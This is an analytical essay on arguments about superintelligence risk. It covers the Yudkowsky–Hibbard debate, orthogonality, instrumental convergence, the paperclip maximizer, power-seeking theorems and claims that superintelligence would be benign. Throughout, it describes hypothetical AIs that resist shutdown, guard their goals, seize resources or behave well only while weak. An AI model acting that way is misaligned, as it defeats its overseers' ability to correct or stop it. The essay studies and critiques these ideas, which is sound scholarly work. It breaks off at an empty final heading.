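The next day Yudkowsky explained why he had singled Hibbard out. The book's editors wanted him to quote named people, and he thought it unfair to judge somebody's half-hour email as if it were a published paper. Hibbard had published the idea in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal, though it was actually *Computer Graphics*. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to any response Hibbard wrote.

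He did not concede the main point. He wrote that the tank story was meant to illustrate a general problem with learning from examples, and that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake. The mistake looks stupid only to somebody who already knows which outcome the programmers had in mind. The AI can't review its code and reject it if it's wrong, he argued, because "The AI *is* the code." While the AI was young, it couldn't fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody would have occasion to teach it that they don't count. Once it could, people's frowns would weigh very little against so many smiles.

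Hibbard wrote again on 7 June, asking whether Yudkowsky thought that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or that it could produce intelligence but must fail to produce friendliness. He thought that the tank network was a failure of intelligence, and that the smiley faces involved an absurd failure of intelligence in one part of an otherwise brilliant machine. He now rejected hard-wired recognition of people and their emotions. Hibbard argued that if Yudkowsky couldn't prove that every reinforcement learning system would fail, he should at least attack a strong version, and set out six conditions for one.

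The machine would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human does, and would keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy. It would combine everyone's happiness using a method, such as averaging, that gave it no motive to change the number of people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what made each person happy in the long term and how people affected one another.

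Some of these conditions prevent a failure that another would allow. Suppose, as an invented example, that two people rate 8 and 2 on a happiness scale from 0 to 10, for an average of 5. If the machine kills the unhappier person and averages only over the living, the result rises to 8, so killing serves its goal. If the dead person counts as 0, the average falls to 4, and killing no longer serves the goal. Yudkowsky dismissed such repairs as rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

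The same day, Robin Lee Powell, another subscriber to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, pointed out a further gap: the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that people don't regard this as long-term satisfaction with life, which involves love, meaningful work and good conversation, and that the machine would share their view. Powell wasn't convinced. He said he would refrain from doing this to people because he cared about what they said they wanted, but Hibbard's machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard answered that the machine would take what people say into account because it is an important part of how they express their emotions.

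Yudkowsky made his best argument in his second reply, on 12 June. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, since any two pictures that differ are easy to tell apart. But it matters which of them the AI counts as a good example, and the pictures don't contain that information. Suppose the AI learns from three human smiles, marked as good, and 12 other things, marked as bad: dogs, cats, boats and a car. Later it comes across human smiles, smiley faces, galaxies and tiny factories. A rule that accepts only the human smiles and a rule that also accepts the smiley faces both fit all 15 original examples. More computing power won't help the AI work out which rule its makers had in mind, and if the makers don't know how it sorted the first set, they can't be sure how it will sort the second.

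He also answered the 2004 proposal. If the machine is rewarded for people's agreement, it might produce tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard answered on 15 June that people largely agree on how to classify things and depend on this agreement to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them, and there is no human consensus that a smiley face is a human. He also argued that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a particular algorithm. Evolution and the scientific method are both examples of it, so the failure of one kind of network proves nothing about other forms of reinforcement learning. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a short summary from the same year, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing an AI that was intelligent enough to control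 the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face. He attributed this to a "preference for drama over reason".

Yudkowsky was right about the central point, and his scenario contains no contradiction. A forger can tell a forged banknote from a real one better than most people can, and he prints forgeries anyway. Being able to see a difference doesn't mean having a goal that depends on it. Hibbard seems to have included in "intelligence" the habit of classifying things as people do, so any machine that went wrong in this way was by definition not very intelligent. Yudkowsky used the word only for the ability to reach a goal, whatever it was. They spent much of the ten days disagreeing about the meaning of the word without quite noticing it.

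Another weakness of the 2004 proposal is that the machine learns who counts as a person from the people it already recognises. If it began to count something else as a person, such as the chirping speakers, it would learn from them too, which would make the error worse. Hibbard's appeal to consensus doesn't help, because the machine can only consult whatever it counts as people.

Hibbard was right about other things. Yudkowsky had shown that the machine could learn the wrong rule, but not that it must or probably would. His scenario needs a machine whose idea of happiness stays fixed while its power grows enormously, and Hibbard had given up fixed values two years earlier. People have a chance to correct a machine that keeps learning what they want, even if that chance later runs out. Hibbard also reasonably wanted his newer work quoted. Yudkowsky refused for convenience, because no paragraph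 in the later papers would be as clear to an outsider. He did keep his promise, and footnotes in the August draft link to Hibbard's reply and mention the 2004 proposal.

### Did anyone fear real malice?

Nobody in these exchanges worried that the machine would hate people. Hibbard's machine was nearly the opposite of Ellison's AM, since its main emotion was supposed to be love. Yudkowsky thought it would destroy the world and Powell thought it would leave everyone in a drugged stupor, but both traced the harm to a goal that its makers had meant kindly.

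In the chapter, Yudkowsky treated the fear of a hostile machine as an argument with a missing step. People reason that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity, and therefore that nobody should build one, without showing that the AI would want to. He called this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after an imaginary futurist who reasons that because superintelligences could bake city-sized cheesecakes, the future will be full of them. He thought people who expected AI to cure diseases were making the same mistake. He blamed it partly on the habit of imagining AI as human, and complained that storytellers say either that AIs will attack with "marching robot armies" or that they will cure cancer, as though all AIs were alike. He thought the task was to choose a particular system whose good effects people could justify in advance.

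This argument answers people who think that intelligence makes a machine hostile. It does not rule out a hostile machine, because somebody could design one to hurt people. Yudkowsky gave that possibility little attention in 2006, and his premise that few people would choose to destroy the world makes it seem remote.

The ill will people worried about was human. Kurzweil had written that AI would reflect our values because it would be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains". This did not reassure Hibbard, because some people's values have made others miserable. He also thought that a few radically more intelligent humans who kept their competitive instincts could create a society most people wouldn't want. In the chapter, Yudkowsky wondered in passing how much damage an "evil augmented human" could do. His first thought was that such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving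 AI.

### Regulate it, build it first or ban it

People who agreed about the danger disagreed about what to do. Three days before the Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in a letter headed *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that none of the speakers seemed likely to call for government regulation of intelligent machines. He couldn't understand why the organisers had not invited James Hughes, the obvious person to do so. Hughes did speak at the next Summit, in 2007. Hibbard thought regulation would work only with a broad public movement behind it, like the movements for the environment and consumer safety. He thought treaties could deal with intelligent weapons, as they do with nuclear, chemical and biological ones.

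Hibbard was somewhat alarmed by the Singularity Institute's apparent plan to build the first AI, a friendly one that would "take over the world before governments have time to react". He thought this was very unlikely to happen, and he accused Yudkowsky of contempt for any regulation.

This is an opponent's account, and Yudkowsky's own is milder in tone. In the chapter he sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A *local* strategy needs only a small group with enough money and skill, a *majoritarian* one needs most people, and a *unanimous* one fails if a single person refuses. Regulation is majoritarian. He allowed that it might work if one badly built AI couldn't do global damage, in which case laws could require researchers to report how they meant to keep their machines friendly. But he expected AI to improve in sudden jumps, so that the first system to get ahead would decide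 the outcome. In that case the first AI had to be friendly, and a movement that needed decades to win over the public would come too late. He added that if the jumps didn't happen, people could switch to the majoritarian strategy.

He also had practical doubts about controls. Governments can monitor plutonium, but computers are everywhere, and laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. He would not campaign for limits on supercomputers, but he wouldn't put much effort into fighting them either.

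Much of this depends on how fast AI improves, which nobody could settle in 2006. The institute's plan also had a weakness, which Yudkowsky himself stated. It required somebody to get Friendly AI right on the first try, before anyone less careful built a powerful AI. He had only recently stopped believing that he knew how to do it.

McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies. Hibbard thought a ban would be shameful, because the technologies could give everyone a much better life, and politically impossible, because every government would have to agree. Yudkowsky also thought a ban was impossible, since giving up a technology usually requires everyone to cooperate. He and Hibbard agreed on little else about policy.

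In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy would work, because a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent" the measures of a lesser one. Yudkowsky often heard a similar objection, that a powerful AI could remove any restriction by rewriting its own code. He replied that being able to do something is not a reason to do it. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he prefers that people stay alive. Similarly, an AI that valued human welfare would have no reason to remove that value.

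An AI might still change its values by accident. He pointed to computer chips with 155 million transistors, which engineers check with formal proofs because they can't repair a chip once they have sold it. An AI might check changes to its own code in the same way. This is only a sketch, and it assumes somebody can write the right values down in a form that a proof can handle. But it does show that Kurzweil's argument is incomplete, because an AI will look for a way round a restriction only if the restriction obstructs one of its goals.

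Hibbard answered Kurzweil that people should "design AI to not want to harm humans", and he correctly believed that the institute agreed. Although the two sides disagreed about regulation and smiley faces, both relied on the machine's motives to keep people safe.

### From an enemy to a specification

Yudkowsky concluded in the chapter that designers should not assume they could monitor or rewrite an AI against its will, keep control of its reward button, or threaten it with superior force. He thought other precautions might be worth having, but the one that mattered was building an AI that doesn't want to hurt people. If the AI ever intended to become unfriendly, the design had already failed, even if its guards stopped it.

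This left researchers to work out what a good goal is and how to make sure that the finished system pursued it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had been Yudkowsky's attempt at the first part. In it he wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for what he wanted to build. The new name does not suggest hatred. In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the problem of the two rules led back to this proposal once he asked how he himself would have sorted the examples if he had known more or thought faster.

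Public discussion of the subject changed less than the theory did. At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky spoke on "The Challenge of Friendly AI" and Steve Omohundro on the nature of self-improving AI. The recorded talks from 2008 cover genomics, social robots and Moore's law, and none has Friendly AI in its title. When the chapter finally appeared in print that year, specifying good goals was still the programme of one small institute and a few sympathisers rather than of the AI field.

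Hibbard also kept working on the problem. He later wrote a paper called *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. In a 2019 note listed on the web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he said that a new book by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had vindicated the paper's ideas.

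## Why would a superintelligence harm people it does not hate?

By 2006 most people who thought carefully about superintelligence no longer expected it to hate anyone, but they were no less afraid of it. Eden reports that in nearly all informed accounts of the singularity, the robot uprising is a fantasy and the danger comes from indifference. Most people on Earth are indifferent to you and you have little to fear from them, so the claim that indifference would be dangerous in a superintelligence needs an argument.

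The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. The superintelligence that people actually build will probably have final goals that give human welfare too little weight, or none.
3. For nearly all such goals, it helps to have more resources and to stop others from interfering.
4. The system will be powerful enough to do both.

If all of this is true, people lose the things they need to live without anyone hating them. Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan a similar list and asked which statements he denied. Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements too full of jargon to judge.

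Whether one system could become so powerful is a question about technology, and the argument about motives simply assumes that it could.

### Where hatred comes from

People take it for granted that a mind can hate, because every person they have known can. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) explains why human minds are so alike. If a mental mechanism needs ten genes to work, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. Natural selection can't build anything complicated from parts that so rarely occur together, so the parts have to become nearly universal first. This is why, according to Yudkowsky, people in every known culture feel anger, fear and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions. Psychologists have since disputed how universal the expressions are, but the genetic argument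 doesn't depend on them.

Resentment plausibly evolved because animals that live in groups gain something by punishing cheats. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) suggests that intelligent aliens might feel it too if they belonged to a social species, because they would also have evolved. He writes that an artificial mind, by contrast, "need not care intrinsically about any of those things", so it could lack resentment without anyone having to remove it.

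Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds, on which humans fill one tiny circle. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Human nature is therefore poor evidence of what an AI will be like.

He illustrates the mistake with old pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. If challenged, the artist may answer that the aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that. People argue the same way about machines when they concede that an AI would not start out resentful but say it would come to resent its servitude once it was clever enough to notice. In a short 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,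 Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people imagine machines as human without noticing it. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil published a study of how people think about God. As Yudkowsky describes it, the subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. They then read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to describe a God who was in one place and did one thing after another. Another group read the same stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in place of God. The experimenters told this group that Uncomp's sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, but they still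 gave the computer human limits, though less strongly than the first group did with God.

These stories were about Uncomp's location and attention, not whether it bore grudges, so they support the argument only by analogy. If people are told that a computer is everywhere and soon lose track of that, they may also find it hard to remember that it has no feelings about them. The bias would lead people to imagine hateful machines whether or not anyone will ever build one, so it can't show that nobody will.

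The map of possible minds is also dated. Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly had in mind systems that engineers would design from scratch, but today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing that expresses grudges. These models are therefore not a random sample of possible minds, which matters for whether a machine could become truly hostile.

### Ability is not motive

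The giant cheesecake fallacy is to infer that a superintelligence will do something because it could. Yudkowsky also found this fallacy in the common prediction that machines will one day do every job better than people and leave them with nothing to do. Anyone who predicts this assumes, without saying so, that the machines will decide to take the jobs.

People who fear an indifferent machine also need to supply a motive, though it doesn't have to be a feeling. Yudkowsky thought that even dividing a mind into ability and motive was a slightly too human way of describing it. He preferred to think of an optimization process, which he compared to a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. Someone who knew what a superintelligence was steering towards could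 likewise predict something about the result without knowing its plans.

### The orthogonality thesis

The *orthogonality thesis*, named by Bostrom, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out which means lead to which ends. On that definition the thesis is quite natural, because a method for finding good plans can serve any goal. It could look for the best way to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

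Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is worth wanting. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could learn everything and still want only to count sand. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man might still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, and a superintelligence would be dangerous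 because of that kind of brilliance.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

The thesis also doesn't favour indifference over hatred. A superintelligence that wants people to suffer is just as possible as one that wants to count sand. Expecting indifference requires a further claim about which goals are likely. The usual one is a rough counting argument that most things a system could aim at have nothing to do with people. In the toy objective U = T + wH, a programmer who simply forgets H gets w = 0, but w can be positive or negative only if H gets into the formula somehow.

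This is a good reason to expect indifference from a goal that somebody picked at random, but developers try to include human welfare in the goal. If they fail, the result might be a distorted version of what they wanted rather than a random goal, and that could be better or worse than indifference.

### Instrumental convergence

In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous if it were sufficiently powerful and its designers were not very careful. He thought it would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", fighting any attempt to unplug it, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

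The argument begins with a system that picks whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A robot plays no chess after somebody has switched it off, so by its own standards a shutdown is a very bad outcome. With more computers, energy and time, it could play more and better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal tells it to care who gets hurt on the way. Better software would help it in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. If somebody changed its goal to draughts, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. (Omohundro lists some exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a goal of revenge to deter attackers.)

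In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That condition is important because it means designers could try to counteract them.

Omohundro also needed a reason to expect that an advanced AI would pursue its goals so consistently, and he took one from economics. If an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and each ticket costs $100, it will spend $300 to end up where it started. Other agents can exploit preferences like these to take its money. Omohundro argued that an AI that could inspect its own design would look for such weaknesses and remove them until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory.

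Bostrom discusses a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker can exploit by offering an agent a set of bets that is bound to lose money. He isn't convinced that every agent would bother to correct such beliefs. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, loses little by being slightly inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting itself. If this also holds for preferences, a powerful AI's preferences could remain somewhat inconsistent, and its behaviour would be harder to predict from a single goal.

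Bostrom turned Omohundro's idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The five he discusses are survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. We don't normally say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

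Giving the system a modest goal may not avoid the problem. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that they are all satisfactory, so it keeps checking. Suppose it is 99.9% sure after the first check and 99.99% sure after the second. The second check raises its chance of success by only 0.09 percentage points, but if checking has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it will continue, and more resources would let it check more. This depends heavily on checking having no downside. If the second check sacrificed even a thousandth of the goal's value, the AI would stop after the first one, because 0.001 is more than 0.0009.

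An agent may also not find extra resources worth collecting if it lacks the technology to use them efficiently, and an agent with strong rivals may find that those rivals have already taken everything. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the argument changes when there are several superintelligences. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the argument doesn't imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

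### Paperclips and atoms

The best-known illustration, which is older than the names of the two theses, comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. He described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake when they designed its goals.

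People sometimes object that nobody would build a machine to maximize paperclips, which is true. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), this is one reason paperclips make a good example. Another is that people have strong feelings about curing cancer or winning a war but not about paperclips, so it is easier to see that the danger doesn't come from a wicked goal.

The machine would not give up its goal of making paperclips, because an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both meant this point to be reassuring. A superintelligence that starts out friendly has a good reason to stay friendly, just as Yudkowsky said he would refuse a pill that would make him enjoy murder. But the paperclip maker has an equally good reason to keep its goal. Bostrom nevertheless concluded in 2003 that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence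 "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could then protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky summed up the danger by writing that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else", a line that writers on the subject have repeated ever since. *But why would the AI kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes it in reply to people who wonder why an indifferent AI wouldn't leave them alone. The post adds that the biosphere contains plenty of energy, which is why animals eat plants.

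Taken literally, the line about people being made of atoms that an AI could use is rather weak. All 8 billion people together weigh something like 400 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth, and rock is easier to collect because it doesn't flee. But a superintelligence that covered the planet with factories and solar panels would take away the farmland, fresh water, and air at a tolerable temperature that people need, whether or not it had any use for their bodies. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. Bostrom notes that human beings could be threats as well as physical resources, and for a machine that is still establishing itself, the threat is probably the better reason to get rid of them.

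Even a slight regard for people might save them. Space contains vastly more matter and energy than the Earth, so a superintelligence that spared the Earth would give up only a tiny part of what it could have. In the toy example, sharing reduced the system's output from 100 units to 60, so it needed a weight on human welfare of more than 0.8 to share. If sharing reduced output by only 0.01 units, a weight of just over 0.0002 would be enough. A weight of exactly zero would not protect people, and a small weight might not either if the machine had to use the Earth's resources first to reach the rest.

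### "It would know what we meant"

Many people who hear the paperclip story think the machine is an idiot. If it can't see that nobody wanted this many paperclips, how could it outwit humanity? Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, raised this objection about an imaginary AI that is told to maximize human pleasure and puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He argued that an AI that misunderstood its instructions so badly would misunderstand most other things too, and would never have become powerful.

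In 2013, soon after the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its future employee Rob Bensinger replied that understanding a wish is different from sharing it. He imagined asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence would have been smart enough to understand him and powerful enough to help. It needn't have hated him. It may have known exactly what he meant and not cared, just as Hibbard's machine could have told a smiley face from a smile without caring about the difference.

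Bensinger argues that telling the AI to do what people mean doesn't reliably solve the problem, because programmers have to give a goal to an early, fairly weak system, before there is a superintelligence that could advise them. If they define "friendly" slightly wrongly, the system may see the mistake better than they ever could once it has improved itself, and it may know that they would be horrified. But it has no reason to correct the mistake, because it still judges everything by the goal that contains it.

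This is a good reply to Loosemore because it shows that he can't infer goodwill from intelligence, but it is less convincing as a prediction about engineering than it was in 2013. Bensinger worried that an early system might not be sophisticated enough to understand an instruction about what people mean. Language models turned out to understand ordinary instructions quite well long before anyone had built a superintelligence. Developers can therefore train a model to act on what people mean while they still control it. But they can't easily tell whether the trained model cares about what people mean or about something that merely coincided with it during training, as the weather coincided with the tanks in Yudkowsky's story about the army.

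### What the power-seeking theorems prove

For years the evidence for instrumental convergence consisted of examples like the chess robot. Alexander Turner and four colleagues formalized part of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a standard model of choice called a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move it between states and it receives a reward that depends on its current state.

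A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent stands at a fork in a path. If it goes left, it reaches A and stays there for good. If it goes right, it reaches another fork, where it chooses B or C and stays there for good. The agent is patient, so only where it ends up matters. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six ways.

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best first move |
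|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, and the same is true of any three different rewards. If A stands for being switched off, staying on is best under most ways of assigning the rewards, though none of them includes a reward for staying on itself. With nine places on the right, going right would be best in nine cases out of ten.

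Turner and his colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, suppose one choice leaves open a matching copy of every possibility that another does, and perhaps more. Then, however the rewards are distributed at first, the first choice is at least as good as the second under at least half of the ways of reshuffling those rewards among the states. They define the *power* of a state as roughly the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each place in the example has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent at A can expect 1/2. An agent at the second fork can expect 2/3 because it can pick the better of two places, so the second fork has more power.

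The idea also applies to the video game *Pac-Man*. Under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, including many unrelated to the score, the best player avoids the ghosts, because a dead player can't reach any other state.

These results are real, but they depend on strong assumptions. The theorems describe *optimal* agents, which always make the best possible choice, and training doesn't usually produce such agents. They also count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, though developers choose rewards for a purpose. "Power" here means having good options, so a school-leaver who picks a broad degree to keep several careers open is also seeking power in this sense. Turner himself later worried that the paper misled people who used it to forecast what training would produce.

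In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires would behave. He finds that in a single choice between options with known outcomes, it is equally likely to prefer any of them. When there is uncertainty, or a series of choices, it will tend to prefer options that leave less to chance and options that give it more choices later. It will also tend to preserve its present desires, as Bostrom expected. Gallow finds no such tendency towards the other things on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that the tendencies he does find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

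A machine's tendency to keep its options open could be real and still be only weak evidence that it would take over the world. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a machine can choose among a million plans, and exactly one of them is to take over the world. If the tendency makes that plan ten times as likely as an average one, the machine still has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing it. A defender of Bostrom can reply that taking over the world could be an early step in a large share of the plans that work best, rather than one plan among a million, whether the goal is to make paperclips or to calculate decimals of pi.

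In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, raises five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems. A central difficulty is that showing an agent would seek some power does not show that it would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the second would be a catastrophe, and an agent that keeps its options open in a small mathematical model is far from seeking that much power.

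Gallow and Thorstad are right about the theorems. No one can use random rewards in a small maze to estimate how likely an AI is to take over the world. But Omohundro's argument about a chess robot doesn't depend on any claim about random goals. If a system can always serve its goal better with more matter and energy, it has a reason to acquire more of both, however many other goals are possible. The criticism therefore makes it more important to know whether a superintelligence would have a large-scale goal for which it could never have enough resources.

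### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The biggest change from Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter is the explanation of how an AI gets the wrong goal. In 2006 he worried mostly that programmers would choose the wrong goal or fail to implement the right one. In the book, developers don't put in a goal at all. They grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, and they can't tell from the numbers what goals it will pursue later.

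Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and sweet food once helped them do so. People came to enjoy sweetness for its own sake and invented sweeteners with no calories, which would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure. They argue that an AI trained to be helpful could similarly end up with strange preferences, which it would satisfy by being helpful only while it had few other options. Once it had more options, it would satisfy those preferences in ways that left no place for living people.

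Some people hope that an AI would keep humans around out of curiosity. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that this could be horrible too, since the AI might preserve human brains in amber or keep only a digital record of how everyone's atoms used to be arranged. Yudkowsky and Soares "mostly expect" a superintelligence to kill people, "but only mostly", which is less certain than their book's title.

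The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger of AI seriously, was disappointed by the book. In his review he calls evolution a poor comparison because developers can do many things that evolution couldn't, such as deciding in detail which behaviour to reward, testing a system in invented situations, and studying what happens inside it. He also objects that the book moves too quickly from an AI with imperfect goals to one that would wipe people out, and that it relies too much on a sudden jump from systems like today's to a superintelligence.

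Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about testing with Yudkowsky's old worry that an AI may behave well only while it is weak. Nobody can safely test one that is already strong enough to take over. This is a serious problem, but how serious depends on whether AI improves in a sudden jump, which MacAskill questions. If it does, people may have only one chance to notice that something is going wrong, but if it improves gradually they will have more, because each system will be only somewhat more capable than the last one they tested.

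### The premise that carries the most weight

The most important premise is that the superintelligence people build will give human welfare too little weight. Orthogonality is easy to accept because it claims so little. Instrumental convergence is more disputable, but it is quite convincing for a system with a large, open-ended goal and no strong rivals. Neither shows that anyone will build a system whose goal leaves people out. Concluding that a superintelligence *will* care about something useless to people because it *could* care only about paperclips is very much like the cheesecake mistake.

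The evidence for this premise has to come from the way people build AI. Bostrom thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that only wants to calculate pi than one that values human welfare, because human welfare is much harder to define. This is a good point about goals that programmers write down, but it is less clear that it applies to systems that learn from human language and that developers train on human judgements of good behaviour. That training would not produce a pi calculator by accident. Developers might still get a system whose regard for people is too shallow or too easily outweighed, and they don't yet have a reliable way to check.

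Bostrom's conclusion in 2012 was more modest than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the values they associate with wisdom, such as benevolent concern for others. The argument supports that conclusion very well. To conclude that everyone on Earth would die, one also has to show that developers will probably fail to instil such values, and that they won't discover the failure in time.

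## Would a superintelligence be benign by default?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that any superintelligence developers built would almost certainly be benign. Some argue that such an intelligent mind might work out what is right and do it. Others argue that a machine might have no desire to rule over anyone because it never had to fight for survival. Still others think ordinary engineering might remove dangerous behaviour long before a system became powerful.

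### A mind clever enough to be good

Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, sets out and then attacks the view that people who reason well in general ought to reason well about right and wrong. The paper illustrates this view with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. Scientists also have the same capacity for sympathy as other people, so their record can't show what a mind without that capacity would do.

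The philosopher Peter Railton has a better argument, which Dung also discusses. Railton suspects that learning to notice what matters morally in a situation depends on learning to notice its other features, and vice versa. He points to psychopaths, who seem to have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove the moral sense from a highly intelligent system without damaging the rest of it. He claims only that the two kinds of ability tend to develop together, not that every superintelligence would be moral.

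A more ambitious version of the argument concludes that a superintelligence *must* act well. It requires three claims to be true, which Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, together calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The first is *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent mind can find out which claims these are. The third is *moral internalism*, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without having some motivation to do it. Together, they imply that a superintelligence would know that killing everyone is wrong and would be motivated not to do it.

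Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Among the same specialists, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards the opposite view, externalism. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27% of the specialists would hold both realism and internalism. The real share is probably smaller, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. A survey can't settle whether the two views are true, but anyone who relies on this argument for safety is assuming a combination that most specialists don't accept.

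Internalism is also weaker than the argument needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motivation does not ordinarily override everything else. Someone may sincerely judge that she ought to keep a promise, feel some pull to keep it, and break it because she wants something else more. A superintelligence could likewise regret what it was doing to people and still do it. In the toy objective U = T + wH, this kind of internalism would at best guarantee that w is above zero, but the system shared only when w was above 0.8.

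A moral superintelligence would not necessarily be benign, because true morality might not be on humanity's side. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if pleasure were the only thing of objective value. A perfectly moral machine would then turn as much matter as it could into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are a poor design for that purpose. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe goes to pleasure. The young Yudkowsky had also accepted that morality might require human extermination.

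### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

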